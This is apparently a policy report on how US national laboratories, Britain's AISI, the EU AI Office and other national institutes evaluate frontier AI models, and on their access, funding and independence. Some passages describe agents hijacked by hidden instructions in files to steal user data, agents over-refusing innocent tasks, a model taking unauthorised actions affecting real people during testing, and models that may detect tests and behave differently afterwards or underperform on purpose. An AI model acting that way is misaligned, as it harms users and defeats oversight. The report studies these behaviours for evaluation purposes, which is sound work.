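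The researchers' observations may be more useful than the scores. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, but volunteers found it distracting, and it told them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Such observations could inform safeguards, such as having models refuse to give untrained people detailed instructions for operating certain equipment.

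The study also showed that a laboratory cannot test every new model this way, because preparing and running such an experiment takes weeks or months. By the time this one appeared in December 2025, OpenAI had released newer models. The researchers recommend running one or more large experiments to find out exactly where AI helps, then creating quick tests of those points for later models. The quick tests would still need occasional checks against real people, since a new model might help in ways the original experiment did not reveal.

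A larger trial suggests that such checks are worth doing. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that mid-2025 models helped beginners less than many experts had predicted. Models have improved since then. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A test with ten volunteers using a much older model cannot confirm or refute that judgement. Los Alamos has shown that a public laboratory can run the right kind of experiment, but it would have to run larger ones more often to check what companies conclude about their own products.

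### Looking beyond one company's product

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, opened an AI security research centre in 2023. The centre's founding director, Edmon Begoli, told The Washington Times (2024) that private companies concentrate on threats to their own products, while researchers at Oak Ridge can study whether AI is developing in a direction that could hurt the United States or humanity. He praised the research at OpenAI and Anthropic but said his team did not have to worry about stock options.

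Begoli's main fear was an AI system connected to almost everything, which would give hackers more places to attack and be hard to switch off. Such a system could do harm without being malicious if it were very good at pursuing a goal that does not match what people want. No single company is well placed to study this danger, because it depends on how thousands of organisations connect and use their systems. The problem suits a laboratory that already works with the Department of Homeland Security and the Air Force, as Oak Ridge's centre did in 2024.

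A broad remit, however, means more research to follow. Begoli said the team's biggest challenge was keeping up with published research, and thought it might need its own AI model to absorb it all. Oak Ridge's budget of about $2.4 billion at the time covered everything from nuclear science to computing, so it doesn't indicate the size of the AI centre.

The government has also tried to pool such expertise. In November 2024 the US centre set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together, assess national security risks and red team models in areas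 including nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

The taskforce is a sensible way for a centre with about $10 million a year to use the knowledge of laboratories with budgets in the billions. The members lend their own experts and equipment, so the centre does not have to hire a weapons physicist or build a secure computer room. But the centre depends on their goodwill, and a laboratory will probably put its sponsor's work before the taskforce's. The number of member agencies doesn't show how many models they have tested together. It is also unclear what will happen to the taskforce if, as reported, the White House takes over supervision of the centre's senior officials.

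### Can a laboratory that buys and promotes AI also judge it?

The laboratories' work on AI threats is small compared with their work on using AI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, and a week later NNSA (2025) asked companies what AI they could offer for national security. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts the programme at $5 billion and reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. That sum is 500 times the US centre's annual allocation, although it may cover several years. In June, NNSA (2026) announced an early result, Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that AI, supercomputers and 3D printing helped to take from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply than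 usual.

Companies whose models need testing also supply the laboratories with AI. Anthropic announced that Livermore would make Claude available to about 10,000 scientists and other staff, one of the largest such arrangements at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Anthropic also offered the department its models and a team of engineers for the Genesis Mission, a partnership that could affect all 17 national laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points to valuable resources the laboratories can offer in return: their scientific data, which could train AI systems, and their supercomputers, which can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects in unusual detail.

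There is a good case for combining the two roles. People who use a model every day find faults that a short test would miss, and scientists who have never built anything with AI agents may misjudge what the agents can do. The weapons laboratories also have experience judging work in which they have a stake, since Livermore both designs and certifies nuclear weapons.

But the laboratories do not have the same incentive to report every danger. If Claude revealed how to build a nuclear weapon, Livermore would have every reason to report it, because protecting that information is central to its mission. A finding that AI agents are too unreliable to run experiments would be much less welcome, since it would count against a programme that brings the laboratories money and prestige. In its report on Livermore, NNSA praises the laboratory's experts in a single sentence for improving the agency's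 understanding of AI risks and for finding ways for the government to adopt AI. At Los Alamos, Nick Generous helped conceive and fund the biology pilot and also co-wrote the proposal for a large "AI Factory" at the laboratories. Nothing suggests that either role distorted the other, but the question would not arise with an outside assessor.

The dispute between Anthropic and the government was about how the armed forces could use Claude, but the Energy Department's review covered all its uses of the company's technology. A disagreement over a purchase could therefore have ended work that protects the public from nuclear misuse. The department could avoid this by signing separate agreements for safety testing that would stay in force if it stopped buying the product. It could also give its evaluators their own budget and assign each evaluation to a laboratory that does not depend heavily on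 the model being tested.

### Using existing centres as outside assessors

One way to separate testing from promotion is to give the testing to organisations outside the Energy Department. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department use existing federally funded research and development centers to assess models under Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. It named four candidates: Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE, and a computing centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have secure facilities and have worked on AI and cybersecurity. A bill in Congress would instead create an evaluation programme within the Energy Department.

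The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified tests and set the threshold.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns the work to a centre, and the developer gives that centre access.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full records.
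4. It sends its sponsor a classified report, which states for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, falls short of it, or leaves the matter undetermined.
5. The director of the NSA reads the report and makes the final decision.

The government already uses a similar arrangement for cloud computing, where outside assessors examine a service's security and an agency then decides whether to accept the risk. Since the centres already have contracts, the Defense Department would avoid the long process of creating a new one. The federation suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, or running a one-year pilot if the money is not available. Even the lowest of these figures is twice the US centre's annual allocation.

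The proposal's main strength is that the centres are independent of AI companies. Their sponsors fund them and their agreements restrict outside work, so a developer could not reward a favourable report with a contract. This independence might also encourage developers to take part. They can't inspect the classified tests, but they might trust an outside assessor to apply them the same way to every company.

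Independence from the government is more doubtful. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would pay the centres, assign their work and receive their reports. The NSA's director would still help to set the standard and decide whether a model met it. A centre might catch a technical mistake, but if the director ignored its report, nobody outside the classified system would know. The check would be much stronger if the centre also had to send its report to the relevant committees of Congress and the director had to explain any disagreement to them in writing.

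To produce anything useful within the order's 30 days of early access, a centre would also need its staff, computers and instructions ready beforehand. The federation wants the changes in place before the agencies settle into their own procedures, but Stanciuc reported that the White House had already finished the framework by early August.

The proposal also keeps the order's narrow focus on hacking. A fuller system would send nuclear questions to the weapons laboratories and biological ones to a laboratory that can run experiments like the one at Los Alamos. The TRAINS taskforce already brings many of these organisations together, so the government could build on it without creating another body, if it gave the taskforce its own money and required it to report its findings.

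## How have other countries built their institutes?

The United States can ask its weapons scientists to check a model's answers, and Britain has an institute with more than 100 technical staff. Most other governments have neither, and few have a domestic company that builds leading models. Several have set up AI safety institutes since 2024 anyway, usually by combining existing organisations. The European Union gave much of the work to a regulator.

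### Institutes made from existing parts

| Country | Start | Form | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Secretariat inside a public IT agency, under several ministries | Testing models, guidance, protecting critical infrastructure |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Centre at a university | Testing methods, including for different languages |
| Canada | November 2024 | Office in the industry ministry with a grant programme | Funding and coordinating research |
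| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state-funded research institute | Testing and research |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Government hub with universities and other partners | Research projects |
| France | January 2025 | Partnership of existing agencies | Testing and certification methods |
| China | February 2025 | Association of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Research exchange and foreign dialogue |
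| Germany | Approved June 2026 | Joint body built on two agencies | Testing models, practical cybersecurity |

Japan put its institute's secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which works on software and cybersecurity, and made several ministries jointly responsible for it. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), Japan's AI strategy of December 2025, revised the following June, assigns the institute to evaluate advanced models and guard critical infrastructure. In January 2026 the institute opened its red-teaming exercises to Japanese security firms.

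France's institute, INESIA, is not a separate legal entity. It coordinates the work of the national cybersecurity agency, the national measurement laboratory and public AI researchers. In a February 2026 roadmap, it promised methods for evaluating and certifying the security of AI systems. Germany has chosen a similar form, building its institute on the federal cybersecurity office and the agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks.

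Like the American TRAINS taskforce, a partnership of this kind can borrow specialists cheaply from its members, but the members' own work will usually come first. For example, the cybersecurity agency may be busy responding to an attack when ministers want a model tested.

Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government had founded in 2022 with S$50 million, as its AI safety institute. A university can recruit researchers who would not join a ministry and who are used to publishing their work, but they have less access to ministers and secret information. Singapore's institute still helped to lead all three of the international tests described below.

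Canada's institute spends much of its money on outside research. It received C$50 million over five years, and the Paris Peace Forum puts the institute's research programme at about C$27 million. Separately, Canada's research council and its signals-intelligence agency jointly fund unclassified projects on secure AI, each worth several million dollars over several years. Japan's institute, by contrast, tests models but commissions no outside research.

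Grants suit slow problems, such as making a model reliably resist manipulation, but are much less useful for warning of a danger in a model released last week. An American philanthropist told the Paris Peace Forum that, at best, five months pass between the call for proposals and payment. Within three months, Britain's AISI changed its estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were growing, so a grant could arrive after the research question had changed.

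Of these institutes, South Korea's most resembles a national laboratory in form, because it belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. An AI law that took effect in January 2026 also gives it a statutory basis, which the British and American bodies still lack. India announced a "hub and spoke" design, in which a government office sets the direction and universities and other partners do most of the research.

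### China's association

China differs more from the others because it has an association of institutions that each keep their own staff, budget and computers. They launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, during the international AI summit in Paris, as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry.

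The association let China bring together some of its best scientists without deciding which ministry should be responsible for AI safety. It also gave foreign researchers someone to talk to. But the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy develop AI models themselves, so they would have trouble meeting the conflict-of-interest condition that American law sets for the operator of a national laboratory. It is also unclear whom a foreign government should call in an emergency, because the association's scientists cannot commit the Chinese state to anything. The association lacks the authority of China's internet regulator, which reviews many public AI services before their launch.

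### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. Unlike other institutes, the office regulates the companies that sell general-purpose AI models. According to the OECD, its mandate goes beyond enforcement and includes representing the Commission in international discussions of AI. It also promotes European AI, so it has some of the same mixed incentives as the ministries that host other institutes.

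Under the AI Act, these companies must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, so it is wider than the US centre's list of "demonstrable" risks.

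WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, explains that the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, while companies with older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information and access to models and to impose fines. Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

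Few people are available for this work. Before the powers took effect, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit at the end of July. Three days later, ABC News reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Those 38 may overlap with the existing unit, so adding the figures together could count some staff twice.

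Even if all 38 were new and technical, the Office would have fewer technical staff than Britain's AISI, and its staff must prepare legal files as well as test models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI but had yet to appoint a head of the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

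The Office's workload has meanwhile grown. An amendment in force since July 2026 gives it sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026)). Many of the best-known chatbots fit that description. Britain has built scientific capacity without legal powers, while the EU's legal powers have grown faster than its scientific capacity. The EU's problem is probably easier to fix, because it requires money and recruitment rather than a new law. Until it is fixed, a company may understand its model far better than the officials who question it.

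### The international network

The AI Office also belongs to an international network of institutes, which began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The other founders were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In July 2026 the network still had the same ten members, which did not include China or India. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work in its mission statement: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting tests, and including countries at every level of development.

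In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The founders had wanted to understand the risks of AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The network's new, narrower purpose is to improve the science of measuring what AI can do. The United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name six months earlier, and the network's more neutral name may have made it easier for the Americans to stay.

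### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, from February 2025, in which members translated over 6,000 prompts to see whether models' safeguards worked in different languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions anyway.

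In July 2025, nine members (all but the United States) ran the third and most ambitious test, on AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks as well as talk (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, using simulated tools such as email or a bank account. Some tasks were plainly criminal. In the rest, the request was innocent, but either a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data, or the request was vague enough that a careless agent might send private information to the wrong person.

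The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous test, which used conversations instead of actions, the best scores had reached about 99%. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such technical failures. The French team concluded that a single overall pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret.

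The Canadian team found that agents were often harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. After examining the records, the team concluded that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, including the attacker's, and not more careful. It took Farsi speakers to notice this, and an institute that looked only at the scores would have concluded that the models were safer in Farsi. Seah and colleagues instead expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

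The test also covered the use of one AI model to judge another's behaviour, which evaluators do to save time. Depending on the language, the better of two judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country that relied on automatic scoring in those languages could easily believe a model was safer than it was.

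Britain led the part on hacking, and the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests. Letting the two models process 5 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues point out that this may not hold for more capable models. Faults in the practice computers appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

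All of this is useful to people who design tests, but it is a weak source of warnings because the samples were small, the two models tested for hacking were already public, and nobody intended to rank current dangers. The network has also been slow to repeat the exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) found no joint test after July 2025, although several generations of models had appeared since then.

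### What members can share

Members can share test questions, translations, software and advice fairly freely. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full ability, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued at the same time that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber test sets, as well as methods that have bypassed safeguards. Publishing this material could help attackers, and test questions can't be used on a model that has already seen them in training.

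Findings about unreleased models are harder to share, although they matter most for early warning. The founding statement mentions sharing the results of national tests only "as appropriate", so a member that finds something alarming has no duty to tell the others.

A newer agreement goes a little further. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, promising to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). They also committed to early warning systems, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with exchanging urgent reports. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google.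 Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries and the EU, have separately proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, but the United States opposes international regulation (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Should small countries pool their work?

At a panel in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with aviation. Singapore builds no airliners, but it could not run a major airport without caring how others build and maintain them (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026)). Teo also thought it unrealistic for a country to build a self-contained "sovereign AI". The comparison explains why a small country should take part, but it doesn't show that the country needs its own full set of tests. Small aviation authorities rely heavily on the certificates of the countries that build the aircraft, though nobody yet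 issues a comparable certificate for AI models.

The best argument for pooling is that it could improve results as well as save money. The Paris Peace Forum notes that a model's measured abilities keep rising as an evaluator spends more on computing. A poor institute will therefore tend to underestimate how dangerous a model is, and ten underfunded hacking tests could be worse than one good one. But more computing does not provide knowledge of languages and local crime. A sensible division would leave the expensive tests to a few large institutes while others studied what they know best, as Kenya did when it wrote ten fraud tasks for the third joint test. France's institute similarly advises evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a test could change, then to start with a light version and go deeper only if it finds something.

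Adan and colleagues object that this arrangement leaves control with the countries that run the models. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools, so there is no evidence that Kenya could have repeated the test or chosen a different definition of harm. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, and there is no documented record of either country running a model in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues accept that the two countries may have preferred this role. They propose that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least part of a test and have the right to publish.

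That proposal is affordable for models already on the market. Adan and colleagues describe a South African project that tested language models with university hardware and some rented computing. It had no outside funding and kept control of its methods and results. The way members have divided the work is a bigger obstacle than money for these models.

The institutes cannot, however, pool access to unreleased models unless they already have it. A developer has good commercial reasons to give access to a government whose market, regulators or security agencies it needs, but few reasons to give the same access to a small country. The record broadly fits this pattern. The Paris Peace Forum found that access had improved mainly for a small circle of national bodies and approved evaluators. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which serves a market of 27 countries. Even Britain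 depends on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the goodwill of the leading companies, and it temporarily lost its early access in September 2026.

The same pattern has less cynical explanations. A company that fears theft will want to give out few copies of a dangerous model, and it may reasonably choose institutes with enough experts to find something useful. Whatever the reason, a small country does not get early access by joining the network.

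Small countries could instead pool their bargaining power and require developers to give a shared team of testers access to their models as a condition of selling in any member country. The EU has done something close to this by giving one office authority over the whole bloc. The European Commission still worries about losing access, and in July 2026 it announced plans for responding if a developer restricts or withdraws access to a model. A looser group would find it harder to stay united, particularly if the United States objected and some members relied on it for protection.

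An institute needs no such bargain to test a model with public weights. Institutes in Nairobi or Ottawa can download the model and test it on the day of its release, although criminals can start using it the same day.

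## How much access to models do public institutes get, and on what terms?

An institute that downloads a model with public weights can study every part of it. With a model such as Claude or GPT, whose weights stay on the developer's computers, the institute sees only what the developer chooses to provide. Britain's AISI and the US centre get much more access than ordinary customers, often including versions without safeguards. But in the documented cases they had about a week or less to test models before release, under agreements that do not legally bind the companies.

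### From the public product to the weights

Testers who have only the public product can learn what an ordinary user could make it do. They can't learn much from a refusal, because they can't tell whether the model didn't know the answer or a safeguard blocked it. Limits on the number of requests may also leave them with too few results for sound statistics. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in its classification of the access outside testers can have.

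Testers can interpret a model's failures more easily if they have a version without safeguards. A developer can give them a copy not trained to refuse dangerous requests and switch off the classifiers that screen questions and answers. If that copy still fails to carry out a cyberattack, it probably lacks the ability, although it might succeed with better prompts or tools. Comparing the copy with the normal version also shows how much protection the safeguards add.

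Developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK's AISI gets them too. It tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). AISI no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet by default.

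Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read the original text, rather than just a summary, can often tell whether a model refused, got stuck or did badly on purpose. The text may also include a statement that the model is probably being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, warns that a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently afterwards. But the reasoning text may leave out things that influence the answer, so harmless text does not prove that the model is harmless.

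Internal documents help testers decide what to investigate. For instance, if they know how much virology a model's training data contained, they can judge whether a poor virology score is plausible. Comparing their results with the company's own would show what either side had missed. Companies often share very little of this information. For one evaluation, METR received only a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not use that statement to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests.

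The deepest access is to the model's internal workings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and testers who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is, even if it is too rare to show up in ordinary testing. For example, if a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, someone who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Testers with access to the weights can also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or search its internal activity for signs of deception.

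Even with this access to a model's internals, researchers cannot yet reliably explain why it produced a given answer, as Ortega (2025) notes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. The weights also don't show who uses the model, with what tools, or how closely the company monitors it.

Companies have reasons to limit deep access. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a skilled analyst, and that a dishonest tester could misuse a copy without safeguards. They think companies can manage most of this risk with expiring accounts, records of what testers did, and visits to the company's premises. A developer can also offer much of the deepest access through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on its servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from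 the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly recommends that security concerns should not stop tests that are critical to safety.

### A week before release

Deep access is of limited use if it comes too late. Testing can influence the decision to release a model only if it happens before release, with enough time for the institute to find problems and for the company to respond. Tests after release can still warn hospitals and banks.

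Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Actual periods have been much shorter. miclchen compiled the most convenient list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by having an AI model collect published statements by developers and testers, then spot-checking the results.

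| Model | Release | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR (private) | Three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US centre | One week, with at least two or three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
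| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US centre | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (private) | Eight days |

AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the period in the European code. The list probably doesn't represent the whole industry, because many developers never state how long outside testers had. Anthropic appears often partly because it publishes the dates, and a company that publishes nothing may give testers even less time.

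Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research faced this problem with Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Declining was more honest than giving a hurried verdict, but it left the public without Apollo's judgement when the model came out.

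Longer access may require the developer to delay a release and assign staff to help. The model may also change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer apply to the final version. Testers could reduce this problem by developing their experiments on an early version and repeating the most important ones on the final one. The voluntary American scheme under Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the European figure, but it covers only models with advanced cyber abilities.

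### What the companies have agreed to

British access began with a political promise in June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would open their models to the government for research and safety purposes (The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*). Written agreements followed on both sides of the Atlantic.

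| Date | Parties | What the public text or announcement promises |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US centre with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release, and joint research |
| February 2025 | British government and Anthropic | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks |
| July 2025 | British government and OpenAI | Closer work with AISI, possibly including a new programme for sharing technical information |
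| December 2025 | British government and Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access" for AISI to frontier models |
| May 2026 | US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing before and after release, research, and support for classified testing |
| May 2026 | AISI and Microsoft | Research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations |

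The first American agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, promised access to "major new models" but did not specify how early or how deep that access would be.

By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated these partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed. It said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but the centre has published far fewer.

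Britain publishes the text of its memoranda with AI companies, but these are short and mostly about other subjects. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one paragraph on AISI, and others on online public services and support for startups. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) also covers possible data centres and AI for government departments. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts 36 months, promises priority access after setting out plans for a version of Gemini for schools. All three are voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind also signed a separate research agreement with AISI, which covers shared data, joint publications and ways of monitoring models' reasoning (AI Security Institute's *Deepening our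 partnership with Google DeepMind*).

None of the public documents sets a minimum number of days, specifies whether an institute may publish a finding over the company's objections, or requires a company to announce that it has stopped giving access. These terms would matter most in a dispute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the planned research in some detail but doesn't address them either. Confidential side agreements may cover some of them.

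xAI has an announced agreement with the US centre but none with AISI, and neither institute's announcements name Meta, Amazon, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Some of these companies may have private arrangements, so the lack of an announcement does not mean that a company has refused.

Developers that invite outside testers may still control the conclusions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of companies by an American advocacy group, outside testers gave Google DeepMind their analyses and raw data, and the company's experts then judged how severe the problems were and wrote the reports. The testers might have drawn different conclusions from the same data. A public institute avoids this problem if it publishes its own report, so the right to publish is almost as valuable as access.

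### How Britain lost its early access

The weakness of the voluntary arrangements became obvious at the start of September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), it was the first time the company had left AISI out of testing before a release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its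 decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

That report came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. When a model has strong hacking abilities, attackers can download something similar within a few months, and 40 days is a large part of that time.

The American government's aim was reasonable, since a country may want to repair its own networks before showing a powerful hacking tool to anyone else. But it could have let Britain test at the same time. AISI and the US centre have worked together on the same companies' safeguards, and British testers might have found weaknesses that American agencies needed to fix.

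### Permission or power?

The European Union can legally require developers to provide access to general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a model's developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents do not show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to help. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

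These powers could give the Office deeper access to models than anything in the published British and American agreements, but its only known uses of them so far are requests for information. The Office was designed to evaluate models when it has a reason to investigate, rather than to test every model shortly before release. By the time it has a reason, the model may already be on the market.

The Code of Practice is closer to routine testing. Companies that sign it promise independent evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues try to make these terms usable. They think evaluators need only basic information and the ability to question the model for a small update, some access to its internal workings if it is clearly more capable, and full access with comprehensive documents for an exceptional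 advance. The scheme would give companies and testers a common vocabulary, but someone must still decide how large an advance is before testing has shown it. A company can also satisfy the Code by hiring a private evaluator, so the Code does not guarantee that any public institute will see the model.

Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, proposes a legal right of access to models after an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write down its argument that the model does not threaten national security. Anything that weakened this argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. A government agency could then examine the relevant documents and the model, including some of its internal workings, and order improvements across the industry. Ortega bases the plan on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous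 biological research.

Officials could more easily justify this plan to companies and courts because it focuses compulsory access on cases where something has already gone wrong. That is rather late for anticipating threats, though the broad definition of an incident helps because it covers near misses. But the developer writes the original argument and could make it vague enough that few events would contradict it, so the agency would need the power to reject vague arguments.

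### Does goodwill make an institute gentler?

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, even if the company never threatens anybody. Staff may give the company an extra month to comment on a draft, leave its name out of a chart, or choose a test that is less likely to embarrass it. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect because no one would have to change a result.

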